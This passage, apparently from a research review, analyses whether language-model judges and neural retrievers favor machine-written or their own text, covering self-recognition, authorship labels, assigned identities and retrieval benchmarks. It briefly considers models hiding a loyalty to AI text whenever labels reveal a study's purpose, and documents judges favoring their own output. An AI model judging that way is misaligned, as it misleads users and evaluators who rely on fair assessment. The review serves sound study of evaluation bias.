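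Models can also be related through training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined "student" models trained on text that another model had written. Judges favored students trained on the judges' own output, especially when the students were smaller or the questions were subjective. Developers often train new models on text from existing ones, so a judge from a different company may still not be independent of the model it evaluates.

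### A preference for predictable text

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges may favor their own text because they favor text with low perplexity. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. A judge could therefore favor its own text without recognizing it.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often each judge picked the first reply in each group. Most of the six open-weight judges were more likely to pick the more predictable (lower-perplexity) reply, and four of them responded to predictability more strongly than people did. They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own reply from those that didn't. For four of the six judges, choices were similar in both sets at the same perplexity difference, so authorship seemed to have little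 additional effect.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are missing from this test because their perplexities weren't available, which is a serious gap because GPT-4 had by far the largest bias score. Wataoka and colleagues added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as more capable substitutes, and these also responded to predictability more than people did. But the data contained no human votes on those models' own replies, so this added test couldn't connect predictability to self-preference.

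Awuni and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they added each answer's predictability to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds, but remained significant. They don't conclude that predictability causes 61% of the effect. Something else, such as similar training, could both make text from the judge's family more predictable and lead the judge to prefer it.

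An invented example shows how large each preference could be under this account once human text is included. Suppose a judge's chance of picking a machine text over a human text depends only on their predictability:

$$P(\text{machine})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\ell_m-\ell_h)}}$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the judge assigns to the machine text (*m*) or the human text (*h*), and *k* is how strongly the judge responds to the difference between the two averages. If *k* is 1 and the human text averages −2.6, the judge would choose as follows.

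| Author of the machine text | Average log-probability | Perplexity | Picked over human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | −1.0 | 2.7 | 83% |
| A related model | −1.1 | 3.0 | 82% |
| An unrelated model | −1.2 | 3.3 | 80% |

The judge picks machine text far more often than human text, whichever model wrote it. Its own text gets only a 3-point advantage over other models' text, similar to the 2 points in Żatuchin's re-analysis of the choice experiments. If judges prefer predictable text, they would also all favor the models that write more predictable prose, and they would favor a person who wrote equally predictable prose just as much.

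The premium is small here only because the three machine texts are almost equally predictable. Predictability differed much more in Awuni and colleagues' data (−0.69 for a judge's own family against −1.38 for the others). With those values, the judge would pick its own family's text over the same human text 87% of the time and unrelated models' text 77% of the time, a gap of 10 points. The account therefore fits the product experiments best if models that describe the same lamp from the same list of features write very similar prose. Models may differ more when they answer open-ended questions, which could be why the judging studies find larger family effects. But no one has measured this directly, and both Wataoka and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues tested predictability only on model-written text.

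In one experiment by Chae and colleagues, judges rated selections that models had made, which removed differences in writing style. Each model had its own pattern of selections, so if judges favor anything familiar, each should still have rated its own selections higher. But the self-preference was no longer significant once Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. This is evidence against a general preference for the familiar, but weaker evidence against a preference for predictable wording, because the experiment removed differences in wording.

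A more direct test, proposed by Awuni and colleagues, would make the same answer more or less predictable to a judge without changing its quality. This is difficult because clear, fluent sentences also tend to be predictable. Wataoka and colleagues found that several judges reward predictability more than human readers do, but this doesn't establish that the extra reward is a mistake.

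## Recognizing the author and being told who wrote a text

A model could favor machine-written text for three reasons. It may respond to the style alone. It may recognize the author and favor the text for that reason. Or it may be told, truthfully or not, who wrote the text and respond to that label. The product experiments had no labels, so only style or recognition could explain their results. The lack of labels is also why Yu doubted that the experiments showed a bias between groups.

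### The case for self-recognition

The claim that models favor their own text because they recognize it dates from 2024, when Panickssery and colleagues showed pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and asked each model which summary it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time across comparisons with summaries by the other two models and by people.

Much of that score could come from distinguishing machine text from human text. If a model always identified the human summary but guessed whenever both summaries came from models, it would average (100% + 50% + 50%)/3 ≈ 67%, assuming the three comparisons count equally. For all three models, human summaries were the easiest to distinguish from their own, and Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its own summaries from those of the GPT models at all. When given one summary at a time, GPT-4 nearly always denied having written it, even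 when it had.

To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to recognize their own. Both models then did so more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned models, preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with recognition. The same relationship held for comparison copies trained to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, to answer at random, or always to answer "1".

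Panickssery and colleagues see this as evidence that recognition causes preference, but acknowledge that it isn't proof. A simpler explanation is that the models learned a way of answering one question and applied it to the other. The training taught them to answer "1" or "2" about a pair of summaries, and the preference question also has two options. A copy trained to pick the longer summary might do so whether the question is about quality or authorship. Its two scores would then rise or fall together without any recognition, which could be why even the comparison copies fell on the line.

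### Two failures to find it

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, based their test on security questions. They had ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, write questions whose answers should help them recognize themselves. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from among one, two or four others.

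No model consistently recognized its own answers. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 also usually picked Opus's answer, choosing its own only 30% of the time. Weaker models generally picked stronger models' answers as their own, and the pattern hardly changed when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. The models seem to have answered the authorship question by judging quality.

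Recognition and preference may also be linked because a model claims whichever text it likes best. Its answers about which text it wrote and which is better would then agree, but the preference would come first. Panickssery and colleagues ruled out one version of this explanation by checking that their extra training hadn't made the models write better summaries, but a model could still be answering both questions by judging quality.

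For some questions, some models recognized their own answers with accuracy above 90%. Answers to these questions often had a characteristic opening phrase, a refusal or unusual formatting. A model may therefore recognize a particular habit without being able to recognize its writing in general.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, and all ten then judged every text. When asked only whether they had written a text, the models were right on average 82% of the time for the short texts and 72% for the long ones. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and no model beat that.

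When the models had to name the author from a list of ten, they were right 10 or 11% of the time, against 10% by chance. They attributed almost 98% of the long texts to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of them. Some models wrote out their reasoning, and it often linked good writing to those two families. GPT-5 credited one text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", but the text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model. GPT-5 also ruled out "gpt-5" as an author on the grounds that no such model existed yet.

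Mistakes like that last one mean the naming test may underestimate recognition, because a model could recognize its own style but get its name wrong. The yes-or-no question avoids this problem, but it depends on whether a model will claim a text. In one case, GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim authorship without certainty. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have trained models not to claim text as their own.

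Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference. That seems right for most models, although a model that fails to report who wrote a text could still be influenced by authorship when it chooses. Neither their study nor Davidson and colleagues' included human-written text, so models might be able to tell machine text from human text but not one model's text from another's. Liu and colleagues' two model reviewers, for example, correctly identified the origin of all 32 research proposals. This ability could contribute to a general preference for machine text, but not to a model's additional preference for its own.

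### Labels that say "human" or "AI"

The *Exercises in Style* experiment by Haverals and Martin also had two versions with labels. Some people and models saw labels that correctly credited one passage to Raymond Queneau and his translator and the other to GPT-4. Others saw the same passages with the labels swapped. A second experiment added GPT-4 to the 13 models and had all 14 write their own versions of the 30 passages. Each model then compared every version with Queneau's, for a total of 17,596 choices. The table shows how often the selectors chose the machine-written passage.

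| Selectors and texts | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping, in points | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's texts | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 | 0.28 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's texts | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 | 0.70 |
| 14 models, texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 | 0.52 |

Cohen's *h* is a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

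$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

People and models both favored whichever passage was labeled as human-written, and the effect was 2.5 times as large for models. All 13 models showed a larger effect than people did, ranging from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Part of the effect may come from Queneau's reputation. When Haverals and Martin changed the labels to "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", models chose the machine text 39.6% of the time with correct labels and 62.7% with swapped ones. They describe this as a comparable bias, but the difference is 23.1 points, about a third smaller than with the original labels. Even when the labels credited the machine text to "an award-winning AI", swapping them changed the rate by 19.6 points. People saw only the original labels, so we don't know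 whether neutral ones would also affect models more than people.

A famous writer's name is some evidence of quality, so taking the author into account isn't always a mistake. But one exercise had a rule that anyone could check: avoid the letter *e*. The English translation of Queneau's passage follows the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials with correct labels and in 23 of 36 with swapped labels, which presented it as the human text. People chose it less often when it had the human label (6 of 33, against 12 of 31 with correct labels). The samples are small, but the models' choices of GPT-4's version under swapped labels were clearly errors, and some models praised it for avoiding the letter.

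The models' explanations also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction passage when it was labeled as human-written, and called them excessive when it was labeled as AI-written. In the experiment with 14 models, swapping the labels changed which text a model chose in 32.5% of cases. The models explained their choices only after making them, so the explanations may be justifications rather than the real reasons.

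Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned this response from human writing that criticizes AI, and from training that rewards answers people like. That is plausible, but their experiment can't test it, because it didn't compare models before and after such training.

### Labels that say "your own"

A different pair of labels produces what looks like the opposite of the bias against models' work that these results might suggest. In the study by Chae and colleagues, models chose 20 story ingredients from 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. To test labels, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had scored almost the same without knowing who made them. The judge then rated each selection again, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another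 language model".

Scores averaged 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. The effect was about the same whether or not the label was true. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label, but the pattern varied between models, as this selection shows.

| Judge | Change from unlabelled score, "own" label | Change from unlabelled score, "other" label |
|---|---|---|
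| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Claude gave higher scores to selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to selections labelled as another model's. Eight of the ten judges gave significantly lower scores under the "other" label than with no label.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. Labelling a proposal as the judging model's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, or about 2% of the range, compared with 7% for the story selections. The label also raised scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered them for feasibility by 0.12. It therefore seems to change what a model expects of a text, rather than simply raising every score.

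The wording avoids a problem with labels that name a model, since some names have better reputations than others. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. As a result, Claude appeared to favor itself and Gemini appeared to disfavor itself, though both models could have been responding to the same reputations.

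A model's response to a name also depends on whether it identifies the name as its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two model names beside each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched its own name with the pleasant words and its rival's with the unpleasant ones at least 90% of the time. Through the API, the preference disappeared, probably because the website adds hidden instructions that begin by identifying the model as ChatGPT and the API doesn't.

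Lehr and colleagues then told the models which model they were. GPT-4o favored the name GPT over Gemini in 94% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when told it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash also favored the name of the identity it was given, though less consistently. Models told that they were Kingo, a model that doesn't exist, favored that name too.

Even a very slight preference could produce percentages this extreme, as in the forced choices between product descriptions. The effects were much smaller when models had more information. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave a score of 5.17 out of 7 to a job candidate who had praised GPT and 4.98 to one who had praised Gemini. When it was told that it was Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. Models significantly favored the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also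 covered security software and medical chatbots.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't just playing the role they had been given, because telling them to be neutral made little difference. But a model could keep playing ChatGPT while following an instruction to be neutral, so this doesn't settle the question. Either way, the experiments measured favor toward names, people and products, not texts. They show that a model can favor whatever it has been told is connected with it. A preference between unlabelled product descriptions needs another explanation, because the model hasn't been told which one is connected with it.

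### Favoring a style and marking down its label

A model can favor machine prose when it doesn't know the author and still mark the same prose down when a label says that AI wrote it. The two responses can simply add up. One way to write this is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{machine})}{1-P(\text{machine})}=s+tL$$

where *P* is the chance of choosing the machine text, *s* is the pull of its style and content, and *t* is the pull of the labels. *L* is 0 without labels, −1 with correct labels and +1 with swapped ones. In the experiment with 14 models, *s* is 0.18, from the rate of 54.5% without labels. The two labelled conditions give a *t* of about 0.53. Correct labels therefore outweigh the small preference for the machine text and reverse it.

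A strong preference could persist under the same label. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, which makes *s* about 2.1. Subtracting 0.53 would lower the rate only to 83%. This calculation is only an illustration, because labels may matter less for products than for literature. The literary experiments can't show how a label would affect a strong preference, because the models had little or no preference for the machine passages to begin with.

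These results still count against in-group loyalty as the explanation for models' preference for machine text when they aren't told its source. If models favored machine text out of loyalty to other AI systems, telling them which text came from an AI should strengthen the preference. Instead, models chose machine text less often when told what it was, and most of Chae and colleagues' judges lowered their scores for work labelled as another model's. Favoring work labelled "your own" or attached to an assigned name looks more like loyalty, but to a single identity rather than to AI in general.

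Models could still be loyal to AI text if training had taught them to hide it, much as people may express less prejudice when they know what a study is about. A loyal model would then favor AI text only when nobody had labelled it. To do so, it would have to recognize the text as machine-written and favor it for that reason, whereas a preference for the style requires neither step. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking selectors which description they think a machine wrote and examining the pairs they get wrong. In those pairs, a loyal selector would choose the human text it had mistaken for a machine's, while a selector responding to style could still favor the machine text.

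If shopping assistants respond to labels in the same way, a rule requiring sellers to disclose AI-written text could reward those who break it. In the experiment with 14 models, the models preferred the machine text 39.9% of the time with honest labels and 65.7% with swapped ones. A single dishonest seller would probably gain less than that difference, because swapping also put an AI label on the human text.

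## Retrieval benchmarks that mix human and machine text

In search experiments, a neural retriever receives only a query and a set of passages, without labels or assigned identities, so if it keeps ranking machine-written passages higher, the reason must lie in the text. To test whether retrievers do this, Dai and colleagues started with two existing collections in which passages were already matched to the queries they answer. SciFact has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 test claims to check against them. NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 test questions.

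Llama 2 then rewrote every passage in both collections, but ChatGPT rewrote only those in SciFact because NQ320K would have cost too much. The instruction was just "Please rewrite the following text", and neither model saw the queries, so they couldn't tailor a passage to one of them. Dai and colleagues merged the originals with one model's rewrites, so that every human passage competed with a machine-written version of itself.

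### Do the twins mean the same?

The comparison is fair only if the human and machine versions of a text answer a query equally well. Dai and colleagues had annotators compare 50 pairs from each collection without telling them which version was which. By majority vote, the two versions were equally relevant to the query in all 50 SciFact pairs and in 49 of the 50 NQ320K pairs. The annotators also rated most pairs equal in writing quality (86% and 90%).

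These judgments serve as a human baseline and show almost no preference. But the annotators were the researchers and their colleagues. They could also call a tie, which a ranking doesn't allow, so a difference too small for a person to mention can still decide which text in a pair ranks first.

The same problem limits the second check, which used an OpenAI embedding model to compare each original's vector with its rewrite's. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means the two vectors point the same way), which leaves room for a small but consistent difference in score. As a third check, Dai and colleagues searched the human and machine versions of the collections separately. On SciFact, the retriever Contriever put a relevant passage first for 54.0% of the claims when it searched the human texts and 55.7% when it searched Llama 2's. The rewrites were therefore about as easy to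 find as the originals when the two weren't in the same collection.

### The Relative Δ measure

Researchers usually score rankings with NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top:

$$\mathrm{NDCG}@k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is 1 if the passage at rank *i* is relevant and 0 otherwise, and *Z* is the sum for a perfect ranking. When *k* is 1, the average score is the share of queries with a relevant passage in first place.

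Dai and colleagues calculate NDCG twice from the same ranked list. The first calculation counts only human passages as relevant and gives *H*, and the second counts only machine passages and gives *M*. The measure of source bias is then

$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{H-M}{\tfrac12(H+M)}\times100\%$$

Negative values mean the retriever ranks machine text higher. When Contriever searched the merged SciFact collection, *H* was 24.0 and *M* was 31.0. The difference, −7.0, divided by the average, 27.5, is −25.5%. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* prints the formula without the ½, which would give −12.7%, but its tables use the version with the ½ and list −25.5%.

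Relative Δ runs from −200% to +200%, so −25.5% is a milder preference than it may seem. A relevant human passage ranked first for 72 of the 300 claims, and a relevant machine passage ranked first for 93, so machine text made up 56% of the correct first results. In general, the machine share is 50% minus a quarter of Relative Δ.

The gap also shrinks when more results are counted. Over the top five, Contriever's Relative Δ was only −5.5%, because both versions of a text often appear among them. If the machine version ranks first and the human version second, the human version still gets 63% of the credit for first place.

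### Results with two generators

The table shows Relative Δ for first place on SciFact. MiniLM and monoT5 are neural re-rankers, which reorder the top 100 results of a simpler search. TF-IDF and BM25 match words and use no neural network.

| Search model | Llama 2's rewrites | ChatGPT's rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −47.0% | −31.4% |
| BERM | −37.0% | −32.8% |
| TAS-B | −45.3% | −22.1% |
| Contriever | −25.5% | −31.6% |
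| BM25, reordered by MiniLM | −42.2% | −64.4% |
| BM25, reordered by monoT5 | −67.3% | −59.4% |
| TF-IDF | +25.6% | +30.5% |
| BM25 | +23.9% | 0.0% |

Every neural model ranked both generators' text above the human text, and neither generator's text consistently ranked above the other's. This fits a general preference for machine text better than a preference for one generator's text. The re-rankers tended to rank machine text higher even though BM25, which supplied their candidates, did not.

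SciFact is small, however. If either twin were equally likely to come first, correct first places would split at least as unevenly as 93 to 72 about 12% of the time. The NQ320K results are much harder to attribute to chance. Contriever put a relevant machine passage first for about 2,540 NQ320K questions and a relevant human passage first for about 2,030. All four neural retrievers favored machine text on this dataset, with Relative Δ between −7.1% and −51.8%.

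### Cocktail

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocktail*, a benchmark of 16 collections, to test how widely the bias holds. They took 15 of the collections from existing benchmarks, covering subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking, and had a small Llama 2 model rewrite each passage. As before, each rewrite kept the relevance labels of its original.

Llama 2 might have seen those older collections in training and used its knowledge of the queries in its rewrites. The sixteenth collection guards against this. It has 800 passages and 80 questions about events between November 2023 and January 2024, which neither GPT-4 nor Gemini could answer unaided. The neural models' average Relative Δ was −39.3% on this collection, compared with −29.7% overall, so leaked knowledge is unlikely to explain the bias.

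An average of −29.7% means that machine text took about 57% of the correct first places. This preference is much weaker than that of language models for GPT-4's product descriptions, which they chose 89% of the time. The ten neural models had fairly similar averages, between −25.1% and −36.0%, but results varied widely between collections. The average was −67.8% for a collection of COVID-19 research and +1.9% for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage.

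Dai, Liu and colleagues also made new rewrites of SciFact with a slightly different prompt. They describe the changes as slight, but Contriever's Relative Δ went from −25.5% to +1.5%, and BM25's fell from +23.9% to +1.1%. A result for one retriever on one small collection may therefore depend on the particular rewrites used. Averages over many collections are more trustworthy.

They report that more accurate models are more biased, with a correlation of −0.77 between accuracy and Relative Δ. Their published averages for first place give a weaker correlation of about −0.62 across the ten neural models. A comparison of four sizes of BERT supports the claim more directly, since the larger versions ranked passages more accurately and were more biased toward machine text.

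All the neural models in both studies were trained on labelled search data. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* found mixed preferences in retrievers without that training, so the benchmarks establish a bias only in neural retrievers trained on such data, which are common.

### Why word matching favors human text

BM25 and similar methods score a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. In Cocktail, BM25 ranked human text higher on 11 of the 16 collections. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such methods favor passages that use the query's vocabulary, whether a human or a model wrote them.

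They had Llama 3 rewrite the passages of eight collections and GPT-4 rephrase the queries, then ran four word-matching methods with both sets of queries. With the original queries, all four favored human text on all eight collections. With the rephrased queries, that preference weakened in all 32 combinations of method and collection and reversed in 16, though the reversals were usually slight. On one collection of everyday questions, BM25's preference for human text fell from 0.366 to 0.014, on a scale from −1 to 1.

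The models' word choices may explain this. When Llama 3 rewrites a passage, it tends to replace "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically". A person's query containing "important" therefore matches the human passage on that word but not the rewrite, while a model's version of the query may match the rewrite.

Huang, Chen and colleagues formalize this for a method that scores a passage by how probable its word frequencies make the query. If *P*_Q(*w*) is how often word *w* appears in queries and *P*_D(*w*) is how often it appears in a set of passages, the average score for that set is at most

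$$\sum_w P_Q(w)\log P_D(w)=-\mathrm{KL}(P_Q\,\|\,P_D)+C$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the passages' word frequencies are from the queries', and *C* depends only on the queries. This limit rises as the two sets of frequencies get closer.

The derivation treats queries and passages as independent, although a relevant passage is related to its query. The measurements are more convincing because, across the eight collections and two kinds of query, the difference in vocabulary match correlated with each method's preference at between 0.93 and 0.96.

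In this experiment, GPT-4 wrote the queries and Llama 3 wrote the passages, so similar word choices were enough to shift the rankings even though the models came from different developers. A model's queries might match its own passages even more closely, but testing this would require the same model to write both.

### What a rewrite can stand in for

Rewriting a passage changes its wording but keeps its facts, so it allows a tighter comparison than the film experiment, where the model's plot summary could describe different events. But the facts, and usually the structure, still come from a person. The benchmarks therefore test whether machine wording helps a passage that a person has already researched. A page that a model writes from scratch may omit the answer or get it wrong.

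These collections also don't include passages that people rewrote. A human editor who tidied up a forum post might also make it easier for a retriever to match. Without that comparison, the benchmarks can't separate the effect of machine authorship from the effect of rewriting.

Llama 2's rewrites in Cocktail are also usually shorter than the originals. In the finance collection, the average passage fell from 133 words to 108. Huang and colleagues had a Qwen model write new versions that were 3 to 45% longer than the human passages. Five retrievers trained on labelled data still favoured machine text in 64 of 70 retriever-collection pairs. But machine text's average share of the top five places, with higher places counting more, fell from about 55% to 52%. Length may therefore explain some of the bias, though the generator also changed.

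Like the paired product descriptions, the benchmarks can't show how often the bias would harm the person choosing, because the human and machine versions of each text contain the same facts.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) use a setup closer to the real web in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. For each of 1,000 queries, they collected ten pages through Google and had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, combine several of them into new articles. When the new articles made up half of the pool, they filled 68% of the top ten places under BM25 and 76% when GPT-5-nano itself did the ranking.

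That is weak evidence of source bias, because the articles had real advantages. The prompt told GPT-5-nano to write like a search-optimization specialist and use distinctive keywords from the original pages, which would help explain why even BM25 favored the articles. They also contained the correct answer more often than the originals (67% against 52%). GPT-5-nano's larger share may not reflect favoritism toward its own text, since the articles took about 80% of the places under both rankers when they made up two-thirds of the pool.

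A second set of articles gives stronger evidence that GPT-5-nano doesn't favor its own text. GPT-5-nano drafted these as clickbait, without using the original pages, and then replaced some of the facts with false ones. When GPT-5-nano was the ranker, the articles took less than 0.1% of the top-ten places, compared with up to 24% under BM25. About 38% of them still contained the right answer, so false statements probably don't fully explain their low ranking.

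Evidence from working search engines is more limited. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) ran a detector on the sites in the top 20 Bing results for 2,000 how-to article titles. The detector classified about 10% of the 10,232 sites with enough text as mostly machine-written, and the paper found no significant sign that these sites ranked lower than the others. This doesn't show that Bing favors machine text, because the sites also differed in age, subject and many other ways.

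### Newer generators and related retrievers

Most of these results are based on text from Llama 2 and an early ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues provide the best comparison with a newer generator. They replaced Llama 2's rewrites in five Cocktail collections with rewrites by Qwen3-32B, a 2025 Alibaba model, and tested the same five retrievers on both sets.

Huang, Chen and colleagues don't use Relative Δ, because it counts only passages with a relevance label. In their example, human text holds six of ten search results, including the first two, but the labelled passages alone make machine text look favored. Their alternative counts every passage in the top five and weights each place as NDCG does. Where each human passage has a machine-written twin, missing labels shouldn't systematically favor either side, because an unlabelled passage's twin is also unlabelled. The two measures differ slightly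 in what they capture: Relative Δ measures which version of a correct answer ranks higher, while the alternative measures how much of the top five is human or machine text.

The table converts the published results into machine text's average share of the weighted places, so 50% would mean no preference.

| Retriever | Llama 2's rewrites | Qwen3-32B's rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 54.7% | 54.2% |
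| coCondenser | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| DRAGON | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| RetroMAE | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| TAS-B | 57.5% | 54.4% |

Qwen's text scored higher than the human text in all 25 combinations of retriever and collection. The bias therefore isn't limited to Llama 2's text, although it was somewhat weaker for Qwen, the newer model.

The table also allows a very rough test for a family effect. ANCE builds on RoBERTa, an encoder from Meta, which also developed Llama 2. If a shared developer mattered, ANCE should lean toward Llama 2's text more strongly, relative to Qwen's, than the other retrievers do. Instead, it had the smallest difference of the five. But RoBERTa and Llama 2 have little in common besides their developer, so this result provides almost no evidence about closely related models.

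Developers now also make retrievers by adapting large language models, so some retrievers are more closely related to text generators. A retriever adapted from a Qwen model starts with the same parameters as a model that writes text, so it could plausibly match Qwen's wording more easily. No published study appears to have tested such retrievers for source bias, or to have crossed retriever families with generator families. The simplest crossed test would need one retriever adapted from Qwen and one from Llama, each ranking human passages against rewrites by both models.

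## Why retrievers favor machine text: predictable wording and training labels

A machine-written version of a passage usually has lower perplexity than the human original, meaning its wording is more predictable to a language model. Researchers have proposed two explanations for why neural retrievers might favor such text. One is that retrievers inherit a preference for predictable wording from the language models they are built on. The other is that they learn it from relevance labels, because the passages people mark as relevant read more like machine text than the rest of a collection does.

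These explanations make different predictions about a retriever that has never trained on relevance labels. It should already favor machine text if the preference comes from the underlying language model, but have no consistent preference if the labels are the cause.

### Rewriting at different temperatures

*Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that retrievers favor machine text because its wording is predictable. In the experiment, Llama 2 rewrote passages from three collections, covering web search, COVID-19 research and scientific papers, at six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token. Raising the temperature makes it pick less likely tokens more often, so its text becomes less predictable, or higher in perplexity. The experiment therefore varies perplexity while keeping the author the same.

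In all three collections, the retriever ANCE gave lower relevance scores to text with higher perplexity, as measured by BERT, with correlations below −0.8. Annotators compared 20 rewrites per temperature and collection with the originals, and judged at least 95% of them equally relevant to the query.

These correlations seem to describe the averages at each temperature, which would leave only six points per collection. With six points, a correlation of −0.8 just misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* ≈ 0.056). Averaging also removes the differences between passages, so a tiny but regular trend in scores can produce a strong correlation. And temperature changes more than predictability, since a model that picks unlikely tokens may use odd words that match the query less well.

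### A regression that can't isolate perplexity

Comparing perplexity and scores across ordinary passages would be misleading, because a passage's meaning affects both. A chatty forum post, for example, may be more predictable than a research abstract and also less relevant to a medical question. Wang and colleagues try to get around this with a two-stage regression. It uses authorship as an *instrument*, something that changes perplexity but has no other effect on the score:

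$$P_d=\beta_1S_d+\text{error},\qquad \hat R_{q,d}=\beta_2\hat P_d+\text{error}$$

*S*_d is 1 for a machine-written passage and 0 for a human one, *P*_d is the passage's perplexity, and *R̂*_{q,d} is the retriever's score for the passage and query. The first stage predicts perplexity from authorship alone, and the second estimates how scores change with that predicted perplexity. A negative β₂ means that lower perplexity raises the score.

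Ten of the 18 estimates of perplexity's effect (six retrievers on three collections) were negative and statistically significant, including five for web search, four for COVID-19 research and only one for scientific papers. On the COVID-19 collection, RoBERTa and ANCE had positive but non-significant estimates, even though both ranked machine text well ahead. Their Relative Δ over the top three results was −48% and −34%, respectively (negative values favor machine text). The estimated effect of perplexity therefore can't explain the bias in those two cases.

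The bigger problem is the assumption that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. Since there are only two kinds of author, the estimate reduces to a ratio of two differences in averages:

$$\hat\beta_2=\frac{\bar R_{\text{machine}}-\bar R_{\text{human}}}{\bar P_{\text{machine}}-\bar P_{\text{human}}}$$

Suppose the machine versions score 0.2 points higher on average and their perplexity is 0.4 lower. The estimated effect of perplexity on score is then 0.2/(−0.4) = −0.5. The estimate would be the same if the retriever ignored perplexity and preferred the machine versions only because they were shorter, since the regression attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity.

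Length and word choice plausibly violate the assumption. Llama 2's rewrites are usually shorter than the originals, and the bias shrank when Huang and colleagues used longer rewrites. The significant estimates are therefore good evidence that machine text scores higher, but not that perplexity is the reason.

Wang and colleagues also found that β₂ hardly changed when they used rewrites generated at different temperatures. But they only checked temperatures from 0 to 0.6, and the perplexity gap between human and machine text barely changed over that range (from 0.41 to 0.38 for scientific papers). The temperature experiment is better evidence for the perplexity explanation than the regression, because it at least doesn't compare text by different authors.

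### Why predictable text might score higher

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a retriever might reward predictability. Before it becomes a retriever, a model like BERT learns by guessing hidden words in text. Let *L*₁ be the error on that task, which is low for predictable passages. Let *L*₂ be the retrieval error for a relevant passage, which they define as the negative of its score. They prove that, under certain conditions,

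$$\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial d}=K\odot\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial d}$$

where *d* stands for the vectors of the passage's tokens, every entry of *K* is positive, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The two gradients therefore have the same sign everywhere. A small change to the vectors that makes every hidden word easier to guess also raises the passage's relevance score. If a machine rewrite is more predictable than the original at every token, it gets the higher score.

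The proof covers retrievers that average their token vectors, replaces one standard operation (the softmax) with a simpler one, and requires three conditions:

1. The query's average vector points in the same direction as the relevant passage's.
2. The weight matrix *W* that turns vectors back into words satisfies *WW*ᵀ = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix.
3. Retrieval training leaves the relationship between the encoder and this word-guessing layer intact.

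The paper's test results seem to count against the second condition. If the condition held, the matrix *WW*ᵀ would have the same overall size (Frobenius norm) as its diagonal. In the figures as printed, the norm of BERT's matrix is about 50 times its diagonal's. This implies that the entries off the diagonal account for nearly all of the total, although Wang and colleagues take it to mean that the diagonal entries are much larger than the others.

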